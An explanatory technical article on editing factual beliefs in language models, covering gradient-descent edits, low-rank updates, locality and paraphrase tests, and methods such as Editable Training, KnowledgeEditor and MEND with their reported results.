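# Editing a language model's factual beliefs by gradient descent, and the limits of the method

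## What it means to write a belief into a language model

Model editing means changing a trained language model's answer to a chosen factual question while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. The editor picks a statement, for instance that a viper is a vertebrate, and adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output agrees with the statement. Researchers began treating this as a distinct problem around 2020. The problem includes both how to make the adjustment and what it achieves. After the edit, the model may have something like a belief about vipers, or it may only give a new reply to one string of words.

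One practical reason to edit a model is that its training text stops at some date, so some of its knowledge becomes outdated. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, list this among the faults that an edit could repair, along with factual errors and toxic text. Collecting better data and retraining would be expensive, and they cite evidence that building larger models would not remove these faults and might worsen some of them. A cheaper remedy is to insert the correct fact into the text that the model reads before it answers. But this does not change the model itself, as Hase and colleagues point out, so the correction has no effect on other questions to which the fact is relevant.

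### How training changes an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Vipers are" it might give 0.10 to "venomous", 0.02 to "vertebrates" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. To produce a sentence, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

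The weights determine the probabilities that the model outputs. They are millions or billions of numbers, most of them arranged in matrices, which the model uses in a series of multiplications to turn the input into the output. No weight is labelled "viper", and the weights used to answer a question about vipers are also used to answer one about Chile. Most of the difficulty of editing comes from this overlap.

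Training needs a measure of how badly the model did, and the usual one, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.02 costs 3.91 (with natural logarithms), a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and certainty costs nothing. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

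new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. The procedure then computes a new gradient and steps again. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen body of text.

An edit by gradient descent is fine-tuning on very little text, sometimes a single sentence. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write down the general objective of fine-tuning, and the objective of an edit is the same thing for one example. Call the prompt x, the target completion y, its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, and the weights θ. The editor looks for the θ that maximises

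log P(y₁ | x; θ) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁; θ)

Each term is the log-probability of one token of the target, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the terms add up to the log-probability of the complete target. If a model splits "vertebrates" into two tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.95, the completion has a probability of 0.019, which the edit has to raise. The loss is the negative of this sum, so minimising the loss maximises the sum. For many examples, we add up their sums.

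The objective comes in two forms. In the first, the prompt is "Vipers are" and the target is a continuation, "vertebrates". In the second, the input is the full sentence "A viper is a vertebrate" and the target is a label, "True". Hase and colleagues worked with both kinds of output, using two small models, RoBERTa-base to label claims as true or false and BART-base to write out answers.

The two forms are not quite equivalent. A label has only two options, so raising the probability of "True" directly lowers the probability of "False". With a continuation, any probability that "vertebrates" gains after "Vipers are" has to come from all the other continuations, including "venomous", which is also true of vipers. A low probability for "vertebrates" before the edit therefore doesn't show that the model treated the statement as false, and raising it may make another true statement about vipers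 less likely.

Hase and colleagues count an edit as successful when the model's most probable answer is the desired one. By this criterion, raising the probability of "True" from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the belief, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.45 does not, although the second shift is four times as large. They acknowledge that the criterion ignores changes in probability that leave the most probable answer the same.

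The objective contains only the prompt, the target and the weights, and has no term for brains, venom or Chile. Because a model has millions of weights and the objective is a single number, a great many weight changes would satisfy it equally well. Some would also update the model's other answers about vipers sensibly, and some would ruin answers that have nothing to do with snakes. Much of the work on editing is about how to choose a good change.

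### Low-rank updates

One way to narrow the range is to restrict the form of the weight change. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of a single row, so the matrix is the product of one column of numbers, b, and one row, a.

Suppose a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and an editor adds such a rank-one matrix to W. The layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + b(a·x). The number a·x measures how far the input points along a, and the layer adds that multiple of b to its output. If the input is at right angles to a, the output doesn't change. This makes the edit appealing to someone who wants to change one fact without affecting the others, provided that the inputs about vipers point in a direction of their own.

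Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft, made low-rank changes into a general method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. They freeze the original matrix W₀ and add to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product BA is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as before. Gradient descent then adjusts only A and B. In practice, a constant also scales their product. After training, one can add BA to W₀ permanently, and the resulting model is no larger or slower than the original.

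*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. A full square matrix of that width has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. The two thin matrices together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

Hu and colleagues found that an even lower rank, one or two, could be enough in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights and matrices 12,288 wide. They could cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. To explain this, they hypothesized that the change fine-tuning makes to a model has a low "intrinsic rank".

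But they tested on tasks such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, so the result does not settle what rank a new fact requires. They also trained only the attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and froze the feed-forward layers, where several later editors looked for facts. Training few parameters does not guarantee a small effect either, because the product BA changes the layer's output for every input except those that A maps to zero.

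### Five sentences about a viper

The objective covers only one prompt, so the edit's effects on other prompts have to be found by testing. Hase and colleagues illustrated what to test with five sentences, four of which the edit does not directly target.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What a good edit does to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main input | A viper is a vertebrate. | Changes it to the target, here "True" |
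| Paraphrase | Vipers are vertebrates. | Changes it in the same way |
| Entailed statement | A viper has a brain. | Brings it into line with the new answer, here "True" |
| Local neutral statement | A viper is venomous. | Leaves it alone |
| Random statement | Chile is a country. | Leaves it alone |

The paraphrase tests whether the edit works beyond one wording. The entailed statement is a harder test because "has a brain" is not a rewording of "vertebrate". The model has to connect the edited fact with another one, that vertebrates have brains.

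Entailment also runs in only one direction. If vipers are vertebrates, they have brains. But if an editor made the model deny that vipers are vertebrates, nothing would follow about their brains, since an octopus has a brain and no backbone. The contrapositive, that an animal without a brain is not a vertebrate, does follow, and Hase and colleagues also tested their models on it.

The last two kinds of sentence measure locality, the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged. A random sentence is the easier test, because Chile and vipers have so little in common that even a clumsy edit may leave answers about Chile unchanged. A local neutral statement shares its subject with the main input but is logically independent of it. Scorpions are venomous but not vertebrates, and frogs are vertebrates whether or not vipers have venom. The published version of the study, *Methods for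 Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023), makes the shared subject part of the definition. In one of its pairs, about a woman named Mary Good, an edit to the award she received should not change the model's answer about where she was educated.

All five viper sentences are true, so they would make a poor test set on their own. An edit that made a model answer "True" to everything would pass. The random sentences therefore have to include false ones, and the collection of claims that Hase and colleagues drew on does contain some, such as the claim that the lion belongs to the genus Vulpes (the foxes). The small models of 2021 performed unevenly on these tests, both before and after editing.

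### Why the first editors spoke of belief

To believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), and the believer need not be thinking about it at the time. It is odd to say that a matrix takes something to be the case, and Hase and colleagues concede that language models may not have beliefs in the sense that people do. They use a more modest sense of the word, drawn from two accounts of belief in animals.

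The first account of belief comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he defines a believer as any system whose behaviour one can predict reliably and extensively by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This definition is broad, and Dennett applies the strategy to clams and to a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. Hase and colleagues quote a later essay, *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1995), in which Dennett discusses a raccoon. He argues that one can call the raccoon's internal state a "registration" or a "data-structure", but the same reasoning leads from that state to the animal's behaviour, so one might as well call it a "belief".

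The second account, from Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, sets more conditions. A belief must be an informational state that is not tied to any one reaction and can combine with other information and with various motives. Some ants carry their dead out of the nest in response to the smell of oleic acid, so anyone who knows that an ant has registered the smell knows more or less what it will do next. By contrast, a man who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach for a tan or stay at home for fear of skin cancer, depending on what else he believes and wants.

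Scrub jays are more like the man than the ant. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) describes experiments in which the birds hid worms and peanuts and later went first to the worms, which they prefer. Once enough time had passed for worms to spoil, the birds went to the peanuts instead. Starzak and Newen also require beliefs to show some sensitivity to new information and some adjustment to evidence. They hold that the main features, detachment from a fixed reaction and readiness to combine, come in degrees, so a state can be more or less belief-like.

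The five sentences loosely match this account. If an edit changes the model's reply to "A viper is a vertebrate" but to no other wording, it has produced something like the ant's response to oleic acid. If the edited model also labels as true the claim that a viper has a brain, the edit has produced information that combines with other information. The match is loose partly because Hase and colleagues ask for "some kind of logical consistency", whereas Starzak and Newen say that a believer's dispositions need not take the form of logical inferences. Also, none of the sentences tests whether the information combines with a motive, which would be hard to test in a model that only labels claims true or false.

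Hase and colleagues present the second account as following Dennett's, but it is explicitly realist. It holds that a belief is an actual inner state with a certain organisation, and it classifies Dennett as an instrumentalist, for whom successful prediction is enough. On Dennett's view, one would check an edited model by examining its answers, as many and as varied as possible. A realist would also want to know what has changed inside the model. Later critics doubt that either view gives an editor a definite thing to edit.

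Earlier papers had spoken of editing "knowledge", but Hase and colleagues preferred "belief" because they wanted to study the beliefs *of* a model, whereas the knowledge *in* a model might be knowledge only to the people who read its output. Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief, so anyone who claims that a model knows something has to show that it is true and that the model has some justification for it. In the 2023 version, Hase and colleagues say simply that "belief" is the weaker term. It also fits what editing can do, since the objective works just as well with "False" as the target for the viper. Hase and colleagues saw no clear way to separate the ability to correct a model's beliefs from the ability to implant bad ones.

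## Raising the probability of one statement by gradient descent (2020)

The most direct way to edit a model is to run gradient descent on the main input alone and stop as soon as the answer changes. Two groups studied this in 2020, one mainly on image classifiers and the other on language models. Both changed the chosen answers with little trouble but had difficulty keeping the other answers intact.

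### The edit loop

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.20 that "A viper is a vertebrate" is true, and the target is "True". The edit repeats four operations:

1. Run the model on the sentence and read off P, the probability of the target.
2. If the target is now the most probable answer, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the loss, −log P, and its gradient.
4. Take one step of gradient descent and start again, unless the number of steps has reached a fixed limit.

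The loss starts at 1.61. With only two labels, the loop ends once the loss falls below 0.69, which is when P passes 0.5. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, formalized this loop as an "editor function" and allowed it up to ten steps. They minimized the gap between the log-probability of the model's top answer and that of the target, which reaches zero exactly when the target becomes the top answer. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, used −log P instead and allowed 100 steps.

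With a large learning rate, one step may carry P well past 0.5 and change the weights more than necessary, while a small rate takes more steps but stops closer to the point where the answer flips. When Sinitsin and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 in a German-to-English translation model that they had prepared for editing, the average edit took 5.5 steps instead of 3.07, and the damage to other translations fell from 0.35 to 0.17 points of BLEU (a standard score of translation quality). But a smaller rate does not always do less damage. When Hase and colleagues tuned ordinary optimisers as baselines, the largest learning rate they tried for plain gradient descent, 0.1, did the least damage on two of their four datasets.

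An editor can also freeze most of the model and change only some layers. Sinitsin and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten classes. They made 1,000 edits, each assigning a random, usually wrong, label to one picture, and measured how much the error rate on the whole test set changed. Plain gradient descent on all layers changed it by 3.8 percentage points on average. Editing only the first of the four main groups of layers changed it by 18.3 points. The best result, 1.77 points, came from editing the third group with RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient.

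### Why one example gives a rank-one update

The damage is easiest to understand in a simplified model. Suppose that all the layers but the last are frozen. They turn each sentence into a list of numbers h, its features, and the last layer has one weight for each feature. This layer multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, which gives a single number, the logit:

z = w·h

The model then converts the logit into a probability, P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). A logit of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the model answers "True" when the logit is positive.

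To find the gradient of the loss, we ask first how the loss changes with the logit and then how the logit changes with the weights. The derivative of −log P with respect to z is −(1 − P), where 1 − P is the prediction error, the distance between the model's probability and certainty. The logit changes with each weight at a rate equal to the matching feature. Multiplying the two gives a gradient of −(1 − P)h, so one step with learning rate η changes the weights by

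Δw = η (1 − P) h

A model that chooses among thousands of tokens has a whole matrix W in its last layer, with one row of weights per token. The prediction error is then a column e, with 1 − P in the target's place and minus the token's probability in every other place. The update is

ΔW = η e hᵀ

where hᵀ is h written as a row. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of h, so it has rank one. LoRA imposes a low rank on the weight change, but here it comes from the gradient itself, because there is only one example.

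Now take another sentence with features h′. The True/False model computes its logit with the same weights, so the edit changes that logit by

Δz′ = η (1 − P) (h·h′)

The learning rate and the prediction error are the same for every sentence. Only the dot product h·h′ differs, and it is large when the two sentences have large values for the same features.

The following numbers are invented. The learning rate is 1 and the prediction error is 0.8, since P starts at 0.20.

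| Statement | Dot product with the main input | Rise in logit | P(True) before | P(True) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A viper is a vertebrate | 4 | 3.2 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| A viper has a brain | 1 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| A viper is venomous | 3 | 2.4 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

The main input flips in one step. "A viper has a brain" stays False, although it follows from the new answer. "A viper is venomous" is a local neutral statement, but it becomes True. Vipers are venomous, but the model is right only by luck, because "A viper eats grass" would also have flipped if it had the same dot product and starting probability.

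A smaller learning rate would not fix this. Each step adds another multiple of the same h to the weights, so the logit of "is venomous" always rises by three quarters as much as that of the main input. The main input's logit must rise by 1.39 for its probability to reach 0.5. By then the logit of "is venomous" has risen by 1.04, which is more than the 0.85 required to flip it. To flip "has a brain" too, the loop would have to continue until the main input's probability reached about 0.88.

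The dot product measures similarity, which differs from logic in at least two ways. Similarity is symmetric, whereas entailment often runs in only one direction. Similarity also doesn't treat contradiction specially. "A viper is an invertebrate" contradicts the main input but has nearly the same wording, and if the two sentences' features have a positive dot product, the edit makes both more probable. Training may have given a network similar features for statements that belong together logically, in which case the edit would spread in roughly the right way, but no step in the loop ensures this.

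### When the features move too

In a real edit, gradient descent usually changes earlier layers as well, so the features of every sentence move along with the weights that read them. Ren and Sutherland worked out a general formula for the effect of one training step on another input, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates. For a model with a single logit, it reduces to

Δz′ ≈ η (1 − P) K(x′, x)

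This is the earlier equation with K in place of h·h′. K is the dot product of two gradients, one for the main input x and one for the other sentence x′. Each gradient lists how that input's logit responds to each weight in the network. If only the last layer can change, these gradients are h and h′, and K is h·h′ again. The formula is now approximate, with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate.

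K is the sum of the contributions from each layer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that for an inner layer too, the gradient from one example is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column δ and a row u. Here u is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For two sentences, the layer therefore contributes (δ·δ′)(u·u′) to K, up to a constant factor. The sentences affect each other through this layer only if they overlap both in its input and in how the answer depends on its output. Freezing a layer removes its contribution, so the choice of which layers to update affects the damage. In a language model, each token of the sentence adds its own rank-one matrix to the gradient, so even a single step can have a rank above one.

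In very wide networks trained with small learning rates, K stays nearly fixed during training, according to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025). The paper adds that Ren and Sutherland confirmed a weaker claim for the fine-tuning of language models, that the relative influence of one input on others remains roughly stable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports similar stability in a network that reads handwritten digits. If this stability also holds during an edit, then which other answers will move depends mostly on what the model treated as similar beforehand. The stability is less certain when an edit takes a hundred steps on a single sentence, since people don't normally fine-tune a model that way.

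When Sinitsin and colleagues edited their ordinary image classifier, most of the damage was to its performance on pictures from the edited picture's original class, which fits this account.

### Limiting how far the weights may move

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, tested fine-tuning as a way to edit facts. Their main model was BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights and fills in blanks in sentences. They took 34,039 facts from T-REx, which matches facts with sentences from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the dancer Natalie Lowe was born in Sydney. To edit a fact like this, they replaced the answer with another of the same kind, such as London, in all the training sentences about it and trained the model on those sentences. They then tested the model on a paraphrase. The collection has almost 38 training sentences per fact on average,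 so the model had more to learn from than a single statement.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the original facts first brought the model's accuracy to 50.50%. Zhu and colleagues then edited 32 facts, fewer than one in a thousand, using gradient descent to change only the last of the model's twelve blocks of layers. The model gave the new answer for 82.50% of the edited facts, but its accuracy on the unedited facts fell to 1.12%.

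Ideally, they wrote, one would minimise the loss on the edited facts on condition that the average loss on the unedited ones rises by no more than a small amount. Enforcing this condition over tens of thousands of facts is expensive. They replaced it with a bound on the weights themselves:

minimise the average loss on the edited facts, subject to |θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ| ≤ δ for every weight i

Here θ₀ᵢ is the original value of a weight and θᵢ its current value. After each step of gradient descent, the procedure moves any weight that has changed by more than δ back to the limit. With this bound and the same block, the model scored 77.84% on the edited facts, less than five points lower than without the bound, and 43.40% on the others, more than forty points higher.

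The result depends heavily on δ. The figures below are for a BERT-Base model without the preliminary fine-tuning. Before the edit, it got 28.85% of the facts right. Zhu and colleagues again edited 32 facts, this time by updating the first block.

| Bound δ on each weight | Accuracy on edited facts | Accuracy on unedited facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% |
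| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% |
| None | 75.00% | 0.30% |

The tightest bound protects the other facts mainly by preventing most of the edits. Zhu and colleagues report their main results for the δ with the highest average of the two accuracies, so those results show the method at its best.

More edits made the trade-off worse. With 512 edited facts in the model that started at 50.50%, the bounded method scored 72.85% on the edited facts and 21.06% on the others when it changed the first block. Mixing unedited facts into the training did not reduce the forgetting in that block, where the scores were 73.31% on the edited facts and 18.51% on the others. Zhu and colleagues concluded that some forgetting might be inevitable when accuracy on the edited facts has to be high, at least if the bound is the same for all weights.

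They also found that editing one block could work better than editing all of them, but the best block varied. In the fine-tuned model, the last block was best for editing 32 facts and the first was best for editing more. In the image classifier of Sinitsin and colleagues, the early layers were the worst to edit, so there seems to be no simple rule for choosing where to edit. Later improvements to fine-tuning, such as those in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) and *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), suggest that some of its poor reputation came from how people had applied it.

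Limiting how far the weights move only roughly limits how much the answers change. Suppose the last layer has 768 features, as in BERT-Base, each with a size of about 1. If every weight moves by 0.004 in the direction that raises the logit, the logit rises by 768 × 0.004, or about 3.1, nearly as much as in the viper example. Mitchell and colleagues make the same objection, citing experiments from 2021 in which limits on the weights failed to prevent serious damage after fine-tuning on a single example.

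Zhu and colleagues also considered two ways of editing a separate memory instead of the network's weights. In the first, the memory stores the features of a blank with the new answer, and the model uses that answer for any blank with similar features. But training gives similar features to blanks with the same answer. If an editor changed Charles Darwin's birthplace from the United Kingdom to France, they argued, the model would tend to change William Shakespeare's too. The derivation above suggests that a gradient step on the last layer carries the same risk, since similar features usually have a large dot product.

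The second kind of memory, used in a system called Facts as Experts, was an explicit table of facts attached to a language model. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the table's entries, the system gave the new answer for 46.88% of the edited facts, because the network's own weights still made the old answers more likely. Fine-tuning the weights that connect the table to the output raised this to 75.00%, but accuracy on the unedited facts fell from 60.38% to 57.38%.

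None of these tests included a statement that follows from the edited fact. Zhu and colleagues left the question of whether an edited fact would carry over into chains of inference to future work. The results therefore show that bounded fine-tuning can teach a model a new answer that it still gives when the question is reworded, but they do not show whether the model would use the new fact to answer a different question.

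### Training a model to be easy to edit

Sinitsin and colleagues took a different approach. Instead of restricting the edit, they changed the model beforehand so that an ordinary edit would do less harm. They called this Editable Training. At each training step, the procedure makes a trial edit with the loop described above, sees how it turned out and adjusts the original weights so that such edits go better. The loss has three terms:

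L = L_base + c_edit · L_edit + c_loc · L_loc

L_base is the loss on the model's normal task. L_edit is the gap that remains between the top answer and the target after the trial edit, so it is zero if the edit succeeded within the permitted number of steps. L_loc measures how much the edit changed the model's predictions on other inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants c_edit and c_loc weight L_edit and L_loc.

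This training can change K in the earlier formula, because the model can learn weights for which the gradient of the edited input overlaps less with the gradients of the other inputs. But L_loc penalises every change to the model's answers on those other inputs, even a correction. If "a viper has a brain" were among them, L_loc would penalise a trial edit that corrected the model's answer to it.

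On the ten-class image task, with the best optimiser and choice of layers, Editable Training cut the average change in the error rate from 1.77 to 0.86 percentage points. The error rate before any edit was almost the same, 6.31% against 6.3%. Weighting locality more heavily reduced the change further, to 0.65 points, but raised the initial error rate to 7.19%. In the translation model, the damage from an edit fell from 0.76 to 0.35 BLEU points at the same learning rate, with no loss of quality before editing. Sinitsin and colleagues did not test the method on factual statements.

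The researchers also tested whether an edit carried over to similar inputs. After correcting the model's label for a difficult photograph, they showed it altered versions of the most similar picture in the test set, and it gave the corrected label about 86% of the time. This kind of generalisation relies on resemblance. It is useful for photographs of the same kind of object, but it would not lead a model to infer a fact about brains from one about backbones.

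Training with this method on the small image task took about 2.5 times as long as usual, even with edits confined to one group of layers. Memory is a bigger obstacle for language models. To learn how the starting weights affect the outcome of a trial edit, the procedure differentiates through every step of the edit, which requires storing the steps' intermediate results. Each step already contains a gradient, so the procedure must also compute gradients of gradients. Mitchell and colleagues note that it also keeps a copy of the original model for comparison. They could not run their own version, which they had not optimised for memory, on models with 2.7 billion weights or more, and Hase and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100 million. The model also has to undergo this training before anyone knows which facts will need editing, and the training itself may change some of its answers.

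## Networks trained to produce the edit (2021)

Plain gradient descent applies the same formula to every edit, even if earlier edits turned out badly. Editable Training improves the outcome by changing the model beforehand, but that takes a lot of computation and may alter answers that no one wanted to edit. In 2021, two groups trained a second network to compute the weight change, without changing the model beforehand. Such a network is a learned optimiser, also called a hypernetwork because it produces weights for another network.

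If g is the learned optimiser, an edit takes the form

new weights = old weights + g(input, current answer, desired answer, old weights)

The network g has its own weights, and training them requires a large collection of practice edits. For each one, g outputs a change to the model's weights, and the training program applies it temporarily. The program then measures whether the model gives the target completion, whether it also does so for paraphrases, and how far its answers to other inputs have moved. Because the edited weights depend on g, the program can use the chain rule to calculate how a small change in g would have improved the result. It adjusts g by gradient descent, discards the trial edit, and starts the next practice edit from the original model. After training, g can produce edits for facts that were not in the collection.

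### KnowledgeEditor

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, built the first of these systems, KnowledgeEditor. Its input is text: the main input, the current answer and the desired one, joined by separators. For the viper, this would be "A viper is a vertebrate", "False" and "True". A small recurrent network, which processes text token by token, condenses this into a single vector. From that vector, further small networks compute the change to each weight matrix W:

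ΔW = s · (M ⊙ G + B)

G is the ordinary gradient of the edit loss, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. M rescales each entry of the gradient, so it can shrink some entries to near zero and reverse the sign of others. B adds a change that doesn't depend on the gradient, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that can switch off the change to the whole matrix.

Producing M and B in full would require the network to output too many numbers, so each is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. For a 768 × 768 matrix, as in BERT-Base, the network has to output 4 × 768 + 1 = 3,073 numbers, while M alone has 589,824 entries. As a result, the network can't set each entry of M independently.

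When De Cao and colleagues left out the gradient, training on a fact-checking task took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy, and accuracy on a question-answering task never reached a useful level.

They trained the network to minimise the loss on the target, subject to a limit on how far other predictions could move:

minimise −log P(target), summed over the main input and its paraphrases, subject to D ≤ m

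D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the old and new predictions on a sample of other inputs. During training, De Cao and colleagues multiplied the limit m by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of edits succeeded, so it tightened as the network improved. Zhu and colleagues had instead limited how far the weights could move. De Cao and colleagues also trained a version with that kind of limit, and on fact-checking it kept only 45.10% of the other answers, against 98.14% with the limit on predictions.

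The fact-checking model was a BERT-Base that labels claims true or false, and each edit reversed one label.

| Method | Target given for main input | Target given for paraphrases | Other answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, first layer only | 100% | 42.24% | 99.44% |
| Gradient descent, all layers | 100% | 95.58% | 86.95% |
| The same with Zhu and colleagues' bound | 100% | 83.30% | 94.07% |
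| KnowledgeEditor | 98.80% | 82.69% | 98.14% |
| KnowledgeEditor trained with paraphrases | 98.50% | 95.25% | 98.55% |

Gradient descent on the first layer preserved the model's other answers, but the edit mostly worked only for one wording of the question. Updating all layers made the edit work for paraphrases too, but changed about one in eight other answers. Only KnowledgeEditor handled paraphrases well while preserving other answers, and it had to be trained on paraphrases to do so.

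Question answering was harder. Gradient descent on all layers of a BART-base model made it give the target answer every time but preserved only 67.55% of its other answers. KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases, produced the target answer for 94.12% of the main inputs and 91.20% of the paraphrases, and preserved 98.56% of the other answers. Most of the preserved answers were wrong, though, because the model had answered only 22.1% of questions correctly before editing. The measure therefore shows that outputs stayed the same, which De Cao and colleagues wanted for systems whose users have already tested them, but it is little evidence of what the model knows.

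The paraphrase test was also fairly easy, because it excluded wordings on which the model was inconsistent before the edit. De Cao and colleagues made the paraphrases by translating each sentence into German and back, and they discarded any to which the unedited model gave a different answer than it gave to the main input.

They defined the task as changing only the predictions that the revised fact bears on. Yet D, like the locality term in Editable Training, penalizes every change to a sampled answer, even a correction that follows from the edit. This matters little when the sample is random, since few of the sampled sentences will follow from the edited one, but it also means that training does not encourage such corrections.

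### MEND: transforming the gradient in pieces

Mitchell and colleagues started from the gradient instead of the text. Their method, Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition or MEND, relies on the fact that each token i adds a rank-one matrix δᵢuᵢᵀ to a layer's gradient, where u is, as before, the layer's input and δ the gradient at its output. A small network takes this pair of vectors and returns a new pair, ũᵢ and δ̃ᵢ. MEND then forms the update

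ΔW = −α (δ̃₁ũ₁ᵀ + δ̃₂ũ₂ᵀ + …)

with a step size α that it also learns. Summed over the tokens, the update can have a rank of 10 or even 100.

The saving is clearest in the number of trainable parameters a learned optimiser needs for one square matrix. A matrix of width d = 10,000, about the size found in the largest models of the time, has 100 million weights.

| Learned optimiser | Formula | Adjustable numbers |
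|---|---|---|
| Linear map from the full gradient to a full update | d⁴ | 10,000 trillion |
| Linear map from the full gradient to a rank-one update | 2d³ | 2 trillion |
| Linear map from the pair (u, δ) to a new pair | (2d)² | 400 million |
| Two layers on the pair, each a product of thin matrices of rank r | 8dr | 8 million if r = 100 |

MEND uses the last design (the rank of 100 is only an illustration, and the count leaves out a few short vectors). It reduces the total further by using one network for all matrices of the same shape, with a separate scale and offset for each layer. The feed-forward part of each transformer block has two matrices, so two networks are enough to edit these parts in any number of blocks.

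At the start of training, each network returns its input unchanged, so the first trial edit is close to an ordinary gradient step, and training moves away from that step only where doing so helps. With random starting weights, the success rate on a small text-generation model fell from 0.86 to 0.27. Without rescaling the inputs, which can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, it fell to 0.02.

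The training loss has two parts:

L = 0.1 · L_edit + L_loc

L_edit is −log P, where P is the probability the edited model assigns to the target given a paraphrase of the main input. L_loc is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on a randomly chosen input. Training never changes the original weights, so it doesn't require computing gradients of gradients, which made Editable Training so demanding.

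By the earlier formula, a plain gradient descent edit to a layer affects another sentence in proportion to (δ·δ′)(u·u′), where δ′ and u′ belong to the other sentence. With MEND, the factor is (δ̃·δ′)(ũ·u′). Training favours a ũ that overlaps with paraphrases and not with unrelated inputs. In the viper example, ũ could keep the part of u shared with "Vipers are vertebrates" and lose some of the part shared with "A viper is venomous". The new factor also need not be symmetric, so an edit about backbones could affect the answer about brains without the reverse being true. A learned optimiser can therefore, in principle, follow an entailment that runs in one direction, but MEND isn't trained to do this because neither of its two losses includes an entailed statement.

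### Results by model size

Mitchell and colleagues compared the methods on models with 82 million to 11 billion weights. In the table below, success is the edited model's average accuracy, from 0 to 1, on main inputs and their paraphrases.

| Model (weights) | Task | Gradient descent | Editable Training | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 (82 million) | Text continuation | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
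| BERT-base (110 million) | Fact-checking | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| BART-base (139 million) | Question answering | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | Text continuation | 0.55 | too large to run | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | Question answering | 0.58 | too large to run | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Text continuation | 0.80 | too large to run | 0.01 | 0.88 |
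| T5-XXL (11 billion) | Question answering | 0.87 | too large to run | 0.04 | 0.89 |

KnowledgeEditor failed almost completely on the large models. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that the mapping from an edit's text to a weight change is too hard to learn, and that a single rank-one mask carries too little information when the target is long.

MEND's lead over gradient descent varies more across models than it appears to in the table's last column. It is large for T5-XL but only two points for T5-XXL, the biggest model tested. MEND also did less damage on text continuation. It raised GPT-J's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by 0.031, compared with 0.125 for gradient descent. However, the targets of these edits were ten-token continuations that another model had written for Wikipedia passages, not facts, and a "paraphrase" was the same passage with its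 beginning cut off.

KnowledgeEditor could change nearly all the weight matrices, and its largest changes were to the attention weights that determine which tokens influence which. Mitchell and colleagues, however, had more success editing the feed-forward weights. When MEND edited the attention weights of GPT-J instead, success dropped from 0.88 to 0.54.

MEND can make several edits at once by adding their updates together. In BART-base, success was 0.97 with five simultaneous edits, 0.89 with 25 and 0.67 with 125. Success for Editable Training was 0.11 with 125.

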